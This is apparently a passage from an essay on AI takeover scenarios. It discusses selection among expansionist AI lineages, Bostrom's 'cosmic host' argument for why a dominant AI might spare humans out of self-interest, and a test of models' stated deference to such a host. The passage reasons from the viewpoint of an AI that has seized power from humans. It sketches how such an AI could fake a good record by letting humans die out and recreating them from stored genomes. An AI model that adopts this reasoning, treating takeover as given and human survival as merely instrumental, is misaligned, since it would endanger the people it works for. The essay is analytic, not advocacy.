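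The greater danger to humans is that AIs that care about them may be less likely to win. If caring about humans and their other scruples together took up a tenth of these AIs' resources, then with *m* equal to 2, their chance of winning a war against an otherwise equal rival would fall from 50 percent to about 45. If they had to win ten such wars in a row, they would be only a third as likely to survive as a side without scruples. So where attack is stronger than defence, conquest brings back the repeated rounds of selection that would otherwise end when unclaimed space runs out.

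Frontier lineages could also spread their goals back to the centre by conquest. If defence is stronger than attack, a warlike lineage can hold the border for a billion years without ever controlling Earth. If attack is stronger, it might take over its own civilization, and human survival would then depend on its goals.

Civilizations might also share territory. A civilization that others trusted could keep spreading through space they already held, but it would have to fight for that space if it had destroyed everyone it met. Selection could then favour restraint, at least towards neighbours able to keep it out.

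### A record of sparing the weak

An AI that expects to meet someone stronger than itself may have a selfish reason to treat humans well. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They could be advanced civilizations elsewhere in a very large universe, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. They might support common norms, which newcomers would have moral and prudential reasons to respect.

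Bostrom wrote this mainly as advice to humans about what kind of AI to build, but an AI that had taken over could reason the same way. It would be stronger than humans but possibly weaker than others in the cosmic host. If it destroys weaker parties whenever doing so brings a small gain, stronger members of the host may expect the same behaviour from it, or feel free to treat it likewise.

The argument also weighs against expansionist goals. Bostrom suggests that the host might care most about whether a new AI is cooperative, which depends partly on how easily the AI can be satisfied. Most humans would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100 galaxies. A host can reach a lasting agreement with an agent that has such preferences by letting it keep a galaxy, whereas an agent that always wants more is harder to cooperate with and more dangerous to have nearby.

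Sparing Earth would take so little of an AI's resources that even a small chance of a reward could justify it. Suppose it takes a billionth of them, and powerful strangers would let an AI with a good record keep half of what it owns but take everything from one with a bad record. Sparing humans is then worthwhile if the AI thinks the chance of meeting such strangers is more than two in a billion. But strangers with other norms might see a reserve for humans as favoritism or waste, and Bostrom himself warns that an exclusive focus on human welfare may be objectionable. The calculation therefore favors sparing humans only if the AI thinks strangers who would reward it for doing so are more likely or more important than strangers who would punish it.

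The aliens would also have to learn what happened on Earth. *What can we say about the cosmic host* notes that civilizations may be unable to verify promises about events deep inside each other's territory. Earth would lie near the center of the AI's territory, perhaps 100 million light-years from the border. An AI could let humans die out, keep their genomes and use them to create a happy population shortly before the aliens arrived. Living humans would therefore be weak evidence that the AI had treated humanity well, unless the aliens could check its history.

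Alien civilizations might learn little that mattered to them from even an accurate record of how the AI treated surviving humans. A civilization strong enough to defend itself would mainly care whether the AI keeps agreements with its equals, and many agents could do that while neglecting the weak. The AI would also have to explain why it seized power from humans. If the aliens considered the takeover a serious offence, they might only partly forgive the AI for it, even if it had spared the survivors.

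Some versions of the argument don't require contact. Bostrom suggests that the host could do something in its own region that the AI cares about, if it expects the AI to behave well. The AI might also think that similar agents facing similar choices elsewhere will tend to decide as it does. If it cares about what happens in those places, it could treat its choice to spare humans as evidence that those agents will be merciful too. According to *What can we say about the cosmic host*, the strength of this reason depends on how similar the agents are, and very different civilizations may not reason alike at all. The essay also describes civilizations that might have no interest in enforcing norms because they prefer to hide, leave others alone or stay dormant for billions of years.

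The essay proposes a minimal set of norms that cooperative civilizations might share, including giving some weight to every being that matters morally, preventing extreme suffering and avoiding irreversible destruction. These norms would favour keeping humans alive. But they are candidates derived by reasoning about agents already inclined to cooperate, and we have not observed any alien norms to compare them with.

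Present-day models show little sign of deferring to a cosmic host. In the follow-up tests in *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, language models chose among three answers in each scenario. Almost all of them, with Gemini as the exception, said they cared least about the answer that favoured the cosmic host. These were stated choices by models that had no territory and no prospect of meeting an alien civilization. An AI that ruled a galaxy would have stronger reasons to consider whether to defer, but it would also need the patience to act now for a meeting hundreds of millions of years away.
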